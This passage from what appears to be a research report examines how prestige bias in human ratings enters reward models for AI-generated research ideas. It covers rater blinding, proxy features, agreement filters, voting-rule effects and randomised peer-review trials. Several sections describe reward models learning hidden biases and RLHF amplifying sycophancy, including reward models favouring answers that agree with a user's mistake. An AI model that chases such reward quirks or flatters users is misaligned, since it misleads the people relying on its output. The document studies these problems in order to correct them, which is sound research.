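| Insiders, blinding removes half the bonus | 0.4 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Insiders, full blinding | 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Outsiders | 0 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Blinding therefore matters most when a collector can afford many raters. It raises the chance that B wins from 0.42 to 0.64 with one rater, and from 0.14 to 0.96 with 25. Partial blinding is also worthwhile, but extra raters help only if the remaining bonus is smaller than the difference in merit. If B were better by 0.3 instead of 0.5, A would still win more often than not with a remaining bonus of 0.4, and adding raters would make A win even more often.

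The same arithmetic applies to style normalization. Suppose half of A's bonus comes from the institute's name and half from its polished writing. Hiding only the name or rewriting only the text would leave a bonus of 0.4, so 25 raters would choose correctly 64% of the time. Doing both would raise that to 96%, provided the rewriting left the ideas intact.

Outsiders are twice as noisy as insiders, and because noise enters the formula as a variance, it would take four times as many of them to match fully blinded insiders (100 outsiders for 25 insiders). But if the insiders can see the names, even a single outsider chooses better than a single insider. The outsider's score for A is usually further from the truth, with a mean squared error of 4 against 1.64, but the outsider's errors go in both directions, while the insider's tend to favour A. The row also assumes that outsiders give no prestige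 bonus, although they have heard of the famous universities even if they may not know which soil laboratory is famous.

Weighting raters can help if some are less biased than others. Suppose five of the 25 insiders ignore the names and the other 20 add the full 0.8. An equal average of all 25 puts B ahead with probability 0.31. Averaging only the five raises that probability to 0.79, although it discards four fifths of the data. Choosing raters who agree with the majority would select the other 20, but checking ratings against known outcomes could identify the five.

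### How a reward model learns prestige without seeing names

As with the citation data described earlier, deleting authors' names does not remove the effect of prestige from labels if the raters saw those names. A reward model can still learn to predict the extra credit raters gave famous authors from whatever else distinguishes those authors' ideas.

Suppose half the ideas in a dataset come from famous institutes and have the same average merit as the rest, but raters add 0.8 to their scores. Multi-site field trials appear in 80% of the institutes' ideas and 20% of the others. An idea with such trials then has an 80% chance of coming from an institute, so its average bonus is 0.64. An idea without them has an average bonus of 0.16. A reward model given only the text can predict the ratings better by adding 0.48 for multi-site trials, which nearly cancels B's merit advantage in the worked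 example. The college would also get the 0.48 if it proposed such trials. A policy trained on this reward would learn to propose them whether or not the research question needs them.

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning know this problem from hiring and credit decisions. According to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), removing an attribute such as gender from a model's inputs is ineffective because other features encode the same information.

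The text of a scientific paper can reveal who wrote it. *Cracking Double-Blind Review* (Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues, 2022) trained a neural network to identify authors from a paper's text and the names in its bibliography. It was right for up to 73% of papers in sets with up to 2,000 authors. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) gave language models only a paper's title and abstract, along with five possible authors who worked on similar topics. The better model, Qwen2.5-72B, ranked the true author first in 42% of cases, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

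Gloire and Mitra contrast this with 11% for twenty graduate researchers, but random guessing would give 20%, so the human result is hard to interpret. Their comparison of candidate lists is more informative. When the other four candidates came from unrelated fields, the model's shortlist included the true author 84% of the time. When they came from the same area, the rate fell to between 51% and 62%. Much of the signal therefore comes from the topic, which neither blinding nor rewriting can remove without changing the idea. A reward model also has an easier task than naming an author, since it only needs to learn which topics and phrases tend to accompany fame.

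Developers could try to train the prestige signal out of the model. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) tested a method in which one network is trained to recover an attribute while another is trained to hide it. Even when the first network seemed to fail completely, the researchers could sometimes still extract a fair amount of the information. Blinding the raters is safer because it keeps the prestige bonus out of the labels.

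Even blinded labels may not keep prestige bias out of a reward model, because developers usually build reward models from language models already trained on text about famous institutions. *Prestige over merit* reports that a language model's judgments of made-up CVs reflected strong assumptions about the productivity and impact of people at prestigious institutions, which exaggerated and sometimes reversed real patterns. A separate test would be needed to show whether such assumptions affect scores for unsigned ideas.

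### From a small bias to a large change in the policy

Random errors in ratings harm reward models less than bias does. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) simulated both by corrupting the ratings used to train models that combine several judges' scores. Random errors did less damage than consistent shifts of up to two points or raters' use of too narrow a range of scores. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how strongly certain features of a text predicted human choices and reward models' choices, and suggests that reward models may also exaggerate subtle quirks in their training data.

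Policy training can enlarge the effect again. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, a fifth of the ratings come from affected raters, who become 15 percentage points more likely to choose one response. This moves the overall preference by only three points, from 50% to 53%, and widens the Bradley–Terry gap by 0.12. The same numbers could apply to a blinded panel in which a fifth of the raters recognise a famous laboratory.

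Policy training usually penalises drift from the original model, with a penalty of strength λ. In the ideal case, a reward gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of producing the favoured response by exp(0.12/λ), which more than triples them if λ is 0.1.

According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a trait becomes more common only if it is already overrepresented among the original model's highly rewarded outputs. If the original model almost never or almost always shows the trait, its frequency can't change much. The reward difference comes from pairs in which only one text has the trait. Pairing institute ideas only with each other, like the matching suggested earlier for citation data, would therefore keep the bonus out of the labels. But the data would then contain little information about how institute ideas compare with college ideas, and the reward model would have to extrapolate.

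The paper also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Developers could run the same check for prestige bias by writing each idea with and without the vocabulary of famous institutes and comparing the rewards.

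### What agreement filters keep

Collectors often discard pairs that raters disagree on. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for several kinds of media, removed 15% of its samples for this reason. Baig and colleagues' confidence and score-gap filters also raised agreement. The worked example shows how misleading such agreement can be.

If two raters each prefer B with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is the same for p and 1 − p. Raters therefore agree on 54% of pairs whether they are right 64% of the time or wrong 64% of the time. Increasing a bias can also raise agreement. If the bonus for A in the worked example were 1.5, two raters would agree 64% of the time, but each would choose the better idea only 24% of the time.

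A filter therefore strengthens whatever the raters have in common. With the original bonus of 0.8, it has opposite effects on blinded and unblinded labels:

| How often the label favours the better idea | One rater | Two raters who agree | Five raters who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names visible | 42% | 34% | 15% |
| Names hidden | 64% | 76% | 94% |

The filter also changes the mix of pairs. Suppose the names are visible, and the institute's idea is better by 0.5 in half of the pairs and worse by 0.5 in the other half. When the institute's idea is better, merit and prestige favor the same idea, and two raters agree 71% of the time. When it is worse, they agree 51% of the time. After filtering, the institute has the better idea in 58% of the remaining pairs. If the filter requires five raters to agree, this rises to 82%. Someone who later checked these pairs against real outcomes would conclude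 that prestige predicts merit well, even though it did not predict merit at all in the original data. Most of the pairs the filter removes are ones where merit and prestige conflict, which a reward model could have used to learn to tell the two apart.

Agreement measured after filtering is even less informative. One filter in *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a test of AI models' taste in long tasks, keeps a question only if every AI judge picks the labelled answer, so the judges' agreement with the labels on the remaining questions is 100% by construction. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) instead chose tasks on which two AI judges disagreed to find out which was closer to human taste, because tasks on which they agreed could not separate them.

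Baig and colleagues nevertheless had a good reason to look for agreement, because a reward model would have no common judgment to learn if every pair split the raters evenly. The second row of the table supports their choice, since filtering makes blinded labels much more accurate.

Even with names hidden, though, a filter that requires two raters to agree discards 46% of pairs like A and B, and one that requires five to agree discards 89%. Averaging the five raters' scores instead would give the right answer 79% of the time without discarding any pairs. A collector who blinds first can reasonably filter to get a small set of clean labels or average to get broad coverage. A collector who hasn't blinded may be better off with the unfiltered data.

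### One reward for raters with different criteria

Raters may also be trying to measure different things. One may care about whether an idea will work and another about how useful it would be. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such differences hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. The paper proves that fitting a single Bradley–Terry reward to such data ranks the ideas by their Borda count, a voting rule. An idea's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another idea in the set.

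*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that training gives higher scores to ideas with higher actual win rates. Training minimizes the total penalty, so it settles on scores where no small change would reduce the penalty further. At those scores, each idea's average predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the ideas that win more often must get the higher scores. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each idea any score, conditions that real reward models only approximate.

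Suppose raters compare three ways to protect wheat from drought: breeding deeper roots, changing the timing of irrigation, and treating the soil with a fungus. One group judges by how likely a project is to work, and ranks them roots, timing, fungus. The other judges by how soon farmers could use the results, and ranks them timing, fungus, roots, because breeding takes many years. If the first group makes up 60% of raters, roots beats each of the other two 60% of the time. Timing beats roots 40% of the time and fungus every time, so it wins 70% of the time on average.

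| Share of raters who judge by likelihood of working | Roots | Timing | Fungus | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | Timing |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.15 | Roots |

Moving a tenth of the panel from one group to the other changes the winner, even though no rater has changed their mind about any idea. Choosing raters partly means choosing the criteria, so a collector who recruits whoever is available is choosing criteria by accident.

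Processing the labels differently can also change the result. In the 60% panel, most raters prefer roots to either alternative, so roots comes first if the developer replaces each pair's votes with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues identify this as a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an option wins.

They also warn that Borda counts are sensitive to near-duplicates, which AI systems produce easily. Suppose the 70% panel receives a second, reworded fungus proposal, and every rater ranks it just below the original. Timing now ranks above two fungus proposals instead of one, so its average rises to 0.77, while Roots stays at 0.70 and loses first place.

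Borda counts tend to favour ideas that most raters find acceptable over ideas that some love and others dislike. This could produce something like consensus bias in the reward even if no individual rater had it. Comparisons also don't record how strongly anyone feels, so a rater who thinks the fungus could transform farming counts the same as one who slightly prefers it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons alone can't always recover the ranking by average strength of preference, no matter how many are collected. Comparisons can recover it if the raters' differences act like the same random noise on every idea, but that condition fails when some ideas are more divisive than others.

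### Modelling raters separately

Modelling raters individually, as Gu and colleagues did with a separate reward model for each, can keep a developer from making this choice by accident. In the wheat example, the developer would see that the panel contains two groups with different criteria. They could then decide how much weight to give each criterion, or reserve some of the policy's proposals for each.

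*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that when there are different types of rater, no method is guaranteed to learn the ranking by average reward without information about the raters. Collectors should therefore record an anonymous rater identifier with every rating, so that they know which judgments came from the same person. Recording it takes almost no effort at the time, and it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

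A full model for each rater needs many ratings from that rater. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward modelling, which needs fewer. It learns a few basic reward functions from everyone's data, then a set of weights for each rater. One function might come to represent feasibility and another novelty, with the weights showing how much each rater cares about them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose an alternative for data without identifiers. Their model gives each option a range of possible scores instead of one, and a wide range suggests that raters disagree about it. They tested this on chatbot answers that some raters had judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. One version attributed 77% and 89% of the variation in scores to the answers themselves when trained on each criterion separately, and 53% when trained on both. Another version, which scored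 each answer near the bottom of its range, preferred a harmful answer on 13% of trick prompts, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model.

That cautious scoring makes sense for harmful answers, but it could be a mistake for research ideas because it would penalise the divisive proposals that a collector worried about consensus bias wants to keep. Scoring each idea near the top of its range would favour those proposals, but it would also reward ideas that appeal to one badly mistaken rater.

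None of these methods removes a bias that all the raters share. If every rater adds 0.8 for a famous institute, every individual reward model will learn to add it too.

### Interacting effects and useful familiarity

The simple model adds the effects together, but they may interact. A famous name may matter more when an idea is hard to judge, and raters who can't see the name may pay more attention to the prose. Suppose hiding the names removes A's bonus of 0.8, but raters now give A an extra 0.4 for its polished writing. This leaves as much bias as removing only half the bonus. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a similar problem in reward models, where correcting one bias can push training towards others that are correlated with it. A study of blinding and style normalization should therefore test them together as well as separately.

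Blinding could also add noise. If a name carries information about whether a plan is feasible, raters who can't see it may guess more. The worked example holds noise at 1 throughout, so it may overstate the gain from blinding.

Raters may favour familiar ideas out of knowledge as well as habit, and a collector who corrects for both can make the ratings worse. Suppose insiders rate the root-breeding idea 0.6 higher than outsiders do, with 0.4 of the difference coming from experience of what works in the field and 0.2 from habit. Only the 0.2 is bias, so subtracting the whole difference would leave an error of −0.4 and raise the squared error from 0.04 to 0.16. If instead 0.2 came from experience and 0.4 from habit, the same correction would lower the squared error from 0.16 to 0.04. To know which case applies, the collector would need outside evidence, such as how similar projects turned out.

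## Randomised trials that hide the author

The 0.8-point bonus in the worked example was invented, but several randomised trials have measured how much authors' names affect reviewers' judgements. In each trial, the researchers chose at random which reviewers saw the author's name, so the two groups should not differ systematically in any other way. Most of the trials took place at journals and conferences, where reviewers judge finished papers or summaries of them, though one used grant applications.

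### One manuscript under different names

Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002, wrote a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, invited 3,299 researchers to review it for a journal. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw neither. For the main comparison, the invitation email named nobody, so reviewers agreed to read the paper before they knew whose it was. These three groups returned 313 reports:

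| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Inoua | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Compared with no name, Smith's name lowered the share of rejections by 26 percentage points and Inoua's raised it by 17. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the numbers of reports, are 13 to 38 points for Smith and 4 to 30 for Inoua. Every reviewer read the same text, and both authors had the same affiliation, so only the names and chance can explain the differences. But the trial used a single paper, and few pairs of authors differ in status as much as Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Inoua, a newcomer.

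Smith's name also raised the ratings on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the information was new and whether the data supported the conclusions. Asking raters to score novelty and soundness separately, as Chen and colleagues did with some of their criteria, would therefore not remove the effect of a famous name.

Kanu Okike and colleagues ran a similar trial at an orthopaedic journal, described in Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016). They fabricated a manuscript and attributed it to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Among the 119 reviewers who completed a report, 87% of those who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not. The 95% confidence interval for the 19-point difference is roughly 4 to 33 points.

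The manuscript contained five deliberate errors. In an interview for Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016), Okike said that both groups found fewer than one on average. Seeing the famous names made reviewers' verdicts more favourable but did not detectably change how many errors they caught. No version carried an unknown author's name, so the trial could not measure whether reviewers penalise obscure authors.

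An older study shows why the comparison group matters. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes how Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve prestigious published papers to the same journals under false names from invented institutions. Three were recognised, and reviewers rejected eight of the other nine. Peters and Ceci did not resubmit a second set under the original names, so we cannot tell how many rejections came from the change of name and how many from reviewers' ordinary inconsistency.

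### Many papers, with and without names

A trial with one manuscript isolates the effect of an author's name, but people collecting preference data also need to know how blinding affects ratings across ordinary authors. Researchers have to randomise many papers to measure that.

*The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing* (Blank, 1991) reports an experiment at the *American Economic Review* that randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to referees who could see the author's name or to referees who could not. Blinded papers had lower acceptance rates and more critical referees. Each paper was reviewed under only one condition, so the comparison relies on random assignment to make the two groups of papers equally good. With this many papers, the groups should be close in quality. The result is the policy's average effect, which could be small even if names matter a great deal for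 a few authors.

At WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining, Tomkins and colleagues instead assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers who saw the authors' names and affiliations and two who did not. They then estimated how much a famous author or institution changed the odds of a positive score, given the blinded reviewers' assessments of the same paper. The odds were 1.63 times as high for papers with a famous author (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.53), 1.58 times as high for papers from the top 50 universities (1.09 to 2.29) and 2.10 times as high for papers from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! and Facebook (1.31 to 3.35). If a paper had a 30% chance of a positive score, a famous author would raise it to about 41%, and one of these companies to about 47%.

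These estimates may be too high because the blinded scores are a noisy measure of quality. If famous authors do write better papers, adjusting for a noisy score removes only part of that advantage, and the rest is mistaken for a bonus for fame. The two blinded reviewers' scores correlated at 0.38, which gives their average a reliability of about 0.55, so roughly 45% of any real difference in quality could remain in the estimated bonus.

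The reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted to review. Those who could see names bid for fewer papers (19.9 on average, against 24.9) and favoured papers from top universities and companies. A reviewer who saw a famous name may have asked for the paper because they already admired the author. Huber and colleagues found that such self-selection can affect ratings. Reviewers who accepted an invitation that named Inoua judged the paper more leniently than those who learned his name only from the manuscript. A collector who lets raters choose which ideas to rate should hide the names at that stage too.

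Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, avoided self-selection by assigning both reviewers and papers at random. The trial covered 657 submissions and 245 reviewers at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. Each submission went to two reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who did not. Reviewers read only a short abstract and a two-page summary, usually of early work, so this trial is the closest of the conference and journal trials to rating research ideas.

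Applicants who had finished their PhDs scored 0.53 points above students on a ten-point scale when names were visible, and 0.18 points above them when names were hidden. The gap between applicants from the top 20 institutions and the rest fell from 0.79 to 0.54. After adjustment for testing several traits at once, the p-values were 0.07 for the change in the PhD gap and 0.18 for the change in the institution gap, so the evidence on institutions is fairly weak. The remaining 0.54 could reflect better research, better writing, or reviewers recognising the work.

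Hiding names cut the gap in acceptance rates between students and others from 12 percentage points to 1. The gap between institutions fell only from 18 points to 17, because scores changed mostly among papers good enough to be accepted either way. The conference accepted about 60% of submissions, but at stricter cutoffs the change in the institutional gap became significant, which could matter for a policy trained to produce only the highest-scoring ideas.

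### Redacted grant applications

Grant proposals are closer to research preference data than papers are, because nobody yet knows how the work will turn out. Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021), in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, tested blinding on 1,200 real applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Black researchers had written 400 of them, White researchers matched on earlier scores and other characteristics had written another 400, and the remaining 400 came from White researchers chosen at random. The team removed names and institutions from a copy of each application, sought three reviews each of the original and the redacted copy, and received 7,155 reviews in all.

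NIH scores run from 1, the best, to 9. Redaction worsened the average score of the matched White applicants from 3.89 to 4.05, while the Black applicants' average hardly changed, from 4.13 to 4.17. In the planned test, these two changes differed by 0.12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.29, so chance could explain the difference. The randomly chosen White applicants' average worsened more, from 3.76 to 4.01, and in a secondary test this change differed significantly from the Black applicants' change. In both comparisons, redaction roughly halved the gap between Black and White applicants.

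This trial was designed to study race, so it gives only indirect evidence about prestige. Reviewers who guessed that an applicant's institution received little NIH funding gave worse scores, even after adjustment for its actual funding. But they guessed after scoring, and a weak application may have led them to guess that the institution was poorly funded.

Nakamura and colleagues give two explanations for the worse scores of White applicants. Reviewers may have been impressed by names and institutions, and redaction removed that advantage. Alternatively, the text may have stopped making sense without the names and institutions. A leading user of a technique might have relied on their name to show they could carry it out, and left out details that a lesser-known applicant would have included. If so, the effect would fade once applicants knew that reviewers would not see their names.

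In the Cosyne trial, applicants prepared anonymous documents themselves, knowing that some reviewers would be blinded. Hiding names still narrowed the gap between students and senior researchers, so lost context can't easily explain that result, although it may explain part of the NIH one. Commissioning proposals written to be read without names is safer for collectors. It also saves time, as redacting and checking each NIH application took between 4 and 12 hours.

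Another NIH-funded experiment changed the names on applications to suggest a Black or White man or woman. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* reports that the experimenters found "little to no race or gender bias", but did not systematically check whether reviewers had guessed the experiment's purpose. Invented names also have no scientific reputation, so even a perfect version of this experiment could not measure the effect of a famous name.

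### Who gained and who lost

In several trials, hiding names lowered the scores of favoured authors, with little or no rise in anyone else's. At Cosyne, the average for applicants with PhDs fell by 0.34 points and the average for students rose by 0.01. The NIH trial showed a similar pattern. Inoua did better with his name hidden, but his disadvantage was not statistically significant among reviewers who had seen his name in the invitation. Only the gap between two ideas matters for preference data, so removing a bonus has the same effect as removing a penalty.

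The trials differ in which institutions benefit from visible names. In Blank's trial, authors at near-top universities and authors outside academia had lower acceptance rates when their names were hidden. Authors at the very top universities and at low-ranked ones were largely unaffected. *Editorial favoritism in economics?* gives the near-top group as ranks 6 to 50. Uchida found a similar pattern, with the largest fall at institutions ranked 6 to 20, although the differences between these finer groups were not significant.

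Tomkins and colleagues found an advantage for the top 50 universities as a whole. When they made the same comparison with Blank's data, the odds multiplier was only about 1.02. The results may differ because of the field, the period or the bidding. Or Blank's near-top universities may have lost ground mainly to the five above them, which a single top-50 category would hide.

The pattern may arise because referees recognise work from the top five institutions even without a name, or because a good name matters most when a paper is borderline. Neither explanation has been tested, but a collector who checks for prestige bias should compare at least three tiers of institution, because comparing only famous and obscure ones could miss a bonus that goes mainly to the middle.

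Results for students also conflict. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues had 530 conference submissions reviewed both with and without the names visible. Reviewers who saw the names favoured papers with senior coauthors, but they also favoured first authors who were PhD students, the reverse of what happened at Cosyne. Okike told Retraction Watch that several earlier randomised studies had found no bias from visible names. Prestige bias therefore seems to vary between fields and kinds of author, so a collector can't simply reuse a correction from another trial.

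### How large these effects would be in preference data

The results can be roughly converted into the units of the worked example, in which the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 1. In the study that compared Smith's name with Inoua's, everyone read the same manuscript, so all the variation within a group is noise. Rejections fell from 65.3% with Inoua's name to 22.5% with Smith's. If reviewers' opinions follow a bell curve, that is a shift of 1.15 standard deviations in Smith's favour. For WSDM, a similar measure is the logarithm of the odds multiplier divided by 1.81, the standard deviation of the logistic curve. For Cosyne, the agreement between reviewers implies noise of about 1.7 points, so a bonus of 0.25 points becomes 0.15 standard deviations.

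The last two columns give the chance of choosing idea B when it is better than idea A by 0.5 but A gets the bonus:

| Names compared | Bonus for A | 1 rater | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names hidden | 0 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Top-20 institution and lower-ranked ones (Uchida) | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Top-50 university and others (Tomkins and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Past presidents and no name (Okike and colleagues) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
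| Nobel laureate and novice (Huber and colleagues) | 1.15 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

A large panel would usually still choose the better idea despite ordinary differences between institutions, but it would usually choose the worse one if that proposal carried a celebrity's name. Blinding is therefore more important for a dataset that includes proposals from a few very famous people than for one drawn from many moderately known laboratories.

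These figures are only a rough guide. The Cosyne estimate is compatible with no bonus, and the WSDM estimate may include some real quality. The reviewers also scored papers one at a time, whereas a rater comparing two signed ideas side by side might pay more or less attention to the names. None of the trials trained a reward model on the reviews, so they don't measure how much of a bonus a policy would learn to pursue.

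### The information in a name

The main argument against blinding is that names are evidence of how good the work is likely to be. If a laboratory has run successful fungal trials for ten years, its next one is more likely to succeed, and a rater who can't see the name lacks that information. Blinding could therefore make ratings fairer but less accurate.

How much a name should count depends on how much the text leaves unclear. Suppose ideas from famous institutes are better by d on average, merit varies within each group with variance τ², and n raters each have independent noise with variance σ². If two ideas have the same average rating, the best estimate still puts the famous institute's idea ahead, by:

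justified bonus = d × (σ²/n) / (τ² + σ²/n)

If d is 0.3 and both variances are 1, the justified bonus is 0.15 with one rater and about 0.01 with 25. As raters are added, their reading of the text replaces the information in the name, but a prestige bias they share does not shrink. A collector with a large panel therefore has little to gain by showing the names. The formula assumes that merit can be judged from the text. If a proposal doesn't mention whether the team can keep forty field sites running, adding raters won't show it.

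Uchida followed the submissions for five years to test whether blinding made scores less accurate. Blinded scores predicted citations and publication as well as unblinded scores did. The papers that each method would have accepted had similar outcomes, and the data ruled out an average difference of more than about five citations. Pleskac and colleagues also found that blinded and unblinded ratings predicted eventual publication similarly well. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both methods, partly because of noise.

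Reviewers who saw authors' names predicted citations no better than blinded reviewers did. If anything, they should have had an advantage, because the scientists who later cite a paper can also see the names, so fame could raise both its score and its citations. However, Cosyne gave blinded scores twice the weight of the others when it chose papers. If presenting there brought a paper more citations, that could have made the blinded scores look more accurate.

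In a second experiment at the same conference, Uchida asked reviewers to predict whether each submission would be published and how often it would be cited. The results suggest that reviewers were too pessimistic about students' papers. Reviewers also expected students to give worse talks, which may matter to a conference but is irrelevant to a reward model. Once blinded scores were taken into account, real differences in quality explained essentially none of the advantage for top institutions. Uchida attributes that advantage to other causes, such as a preference for those institutions.

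Some evidence suggests that blinding can improve the quality of reviews. In *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, a randomised trial in internal medicine, reviews of blinded manuscripts averaged 3.5 out of 5 for quality, and reviews of unblinded manuscripts averaged 3.1. In Okike's trial, seeing the names did not help reviewers find errors. The available evidence therefore gives little reason to think that hiding names makes ratings less accurate when raters judge only the idea.

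The argument is stronger when someone has to decide which team to fund. NIH reviewers are supposed to judge the investigators and their environment as well as the science. A funder who ignored this information might pay for an excellent plan that the applicants couldn't carry out. About 28% of reviewers of the redacted applications disagreed that anonymous applications could receive a fair, thorough and competent review. They may be right about funding decisions, but we can't tell from the NIH trial, which recorded scores and not what the projects later achieved.

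Organisations may also abandon blinding for practical reasons. Laband's *Does the 'blindness' of peer review influence manuscript selection efficiency?* quotes the editor of the *American Economic Review* as saying that the journal adopted blinding largely because of Blank's results. The journal dropped the policy in 2011. Its announcement, reproduced in Crooked Timber's *Should the American Economic Review drop double anonymous review* (2011), cited administrative costs and the ease of finding authors with a search engine. Neither would be much of a problem for unpublished ideas commissioned for a dataset.

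### Revealing the author after the idea is scored

A funder can use both kinds of information by having reviewers score the idea without knowing whose it is, then see the names and judge whether the team can carry it out. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that such two-stage designs deserve attention, but did not test one.

WSDM 2017 provides a partial test, because the conference revealed the authors to everyone once the scores were in. During the discussion that followed, reviewers who had been blinded changed 41 scores and the others changed 32. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the changes were of similar size in both groups, so learning the names did not seem to make the blinded reviewers reconsider more than the others did. But Tomkins and colleagues do not report whether the changes favoured famous authors. The reviewers were also discussing the papers, so the names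 were not the only new information.

Only the first score should be used to train the reward model, but the second can help measure bias. Suppose a soil scientist gives the fungus proposal 3.5 before she knows its source and 4.1 after she learns that it came from a famous institute. If she was asked to judge only the idea both times, the 0.6 increase suggests prestige bias. It may understate the bias, though, because people often hesitate to change an answer they have just given. A separate group that sees the names from the start would give a cleaner estimate.

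The collector should also reveal names only after a rater has scored every idea in the batch. A rater who learns that the fungus proposal came from a particular institute may recognise the next proposal from that institute, even if it is unsigned.

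## Conference records on how well anonymity holds

Records from conferences that changed their anonymity rules, or whose anonymity was incomplete, show how blinding works in practice, when reviewers may recognise a paper or find it online. These records cover thousands of papers, but researchers did not decide at random who saw the names, as they would in a randomised trial, so other explanations are harder to rule out.

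### A conference that began hiding names

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference, showed reviewers the authors' names in 2017 and hid them starting in 2018. Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, split each year's papers into thirds by how often the authors' earlier work had been cited. Scores for the top third fell after the change (p = 0.0035), while scores for the other two thirds did not change significantly. Scores did not change significantly for any third between 2018 and 2019, both with names hidden.

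As in several of the trials, well-known authors lost some of their advantage and others did not clearly gain. But a regression found no steady change across all levels of prestige (p = 0.68). Acceptance rates hardly changed either, probably because many of the affected papers were good enough without the bonus. A reward model is trained on scores or comparisons, so it could still learn a bonus that changed few acceptances.

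Reviewers of the same paper disagreed more once the names were hidden, perhaps because they had lost a cue they all used. Papers rejected in 2018 also received fewer citations over two years than papers rejected in 2017, which suggests that blinded reviewers rejected fewer good papers. Sun and colleagues offer a less favourable explanation, that blinded reviewers may have been harsher on risky ideas once a famous author could no longer vouch for them. Novel work often gathers citations slowly, so this could produce the same result. In that case, blinding would have reduced prestige bias but increased consensus bias.

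In 2020 ICLR also cut its rating scale from ten options to four, and the link between prestige and acceptance weakened (p = 0.029). A coarser scale may make it harder for reviewers to raise a score slightly because of prestige. If so, asking raters to choose between two ideas might also reduce this bias, but the evidence comes from one change at one conference.

### Papers that reviewers could look up

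In November 2025, a fault in OpenReview, the website that many AI conferences use for reviewing, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers. Some researchers responded by calling for fully open review. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, used ICLR 2026 to estimate how fully open review would affect ratings. They counted a paper as open if its authors had posted a public preprint before reviewing began, and as blind if no preprint appeared before the decisions. They excluded papers whose preprints appeared in between.

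They analysed ratings for 18,789 submissions, but report the sizes of the groups only for the 13,726 that received a decision. Of these, 5,189 were open, 6,700 were blind and 1,837 fell in between. They also sorted authors' institutions into ten tiers, from the world's top universities and industrial laboratories down to unranked ones. The slopes below show how many points the average rating rose for each step up in tier, on a scale from 0 to 10:

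| Institution used for each paper | Slope, blind | Slope, open | Difference from bottom tier to top | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author's | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.06 | 0.306 |
| Most prestigious author's | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.14 | 0.041 |
| Average over all authors | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.19 | 0.008 |

The largest difference is 0.19 points, less than a tenth of the two-point gap between neighbouring scores on ICLR's scale. After a standard correction for running three tests, only the difference in the last row would remain significant. The differences for citation counts and three similar measures of reputation were mostly in the same direction, but Zhao and colleagues did not test them because they had data on too few authors.

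The effect was largest near the borderline for acceptance. Among open papers, each step up in the most prestigious author's tier raised the chance of averaging at least 4.5 by 2.5 percentage points, but raised the chance of reaching an average of 2 or 7 by only 0.2 or 0.3 points. Many papers sit near the borderline, so even a uniform bonus would move more of them across it, and the pattern isn't necessarily evidence that reviewers rely on names more when they are unsure. Similarly, a small bonus in preference data changes the label only when two ideas would otherwise be rated about equally.

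### Why ratings still rise with prestige under blinding

Ratings of blind papers also rose with prestige. With prestige averaged over all authors, the top tier scored about 0.45 points above the bottom one, 70% of the rise among open papers. Zhao and colleagues attribute this remaining rise to the content of the papers, and well-known groups may write better ones. But some reviewers of blind papers may have recognised the authors. Reviewers may also like the expensive or fashionable topics that famous institutions work on, even when they have no idea who wrote the paper. We cannot separate these explanations using the rating records.

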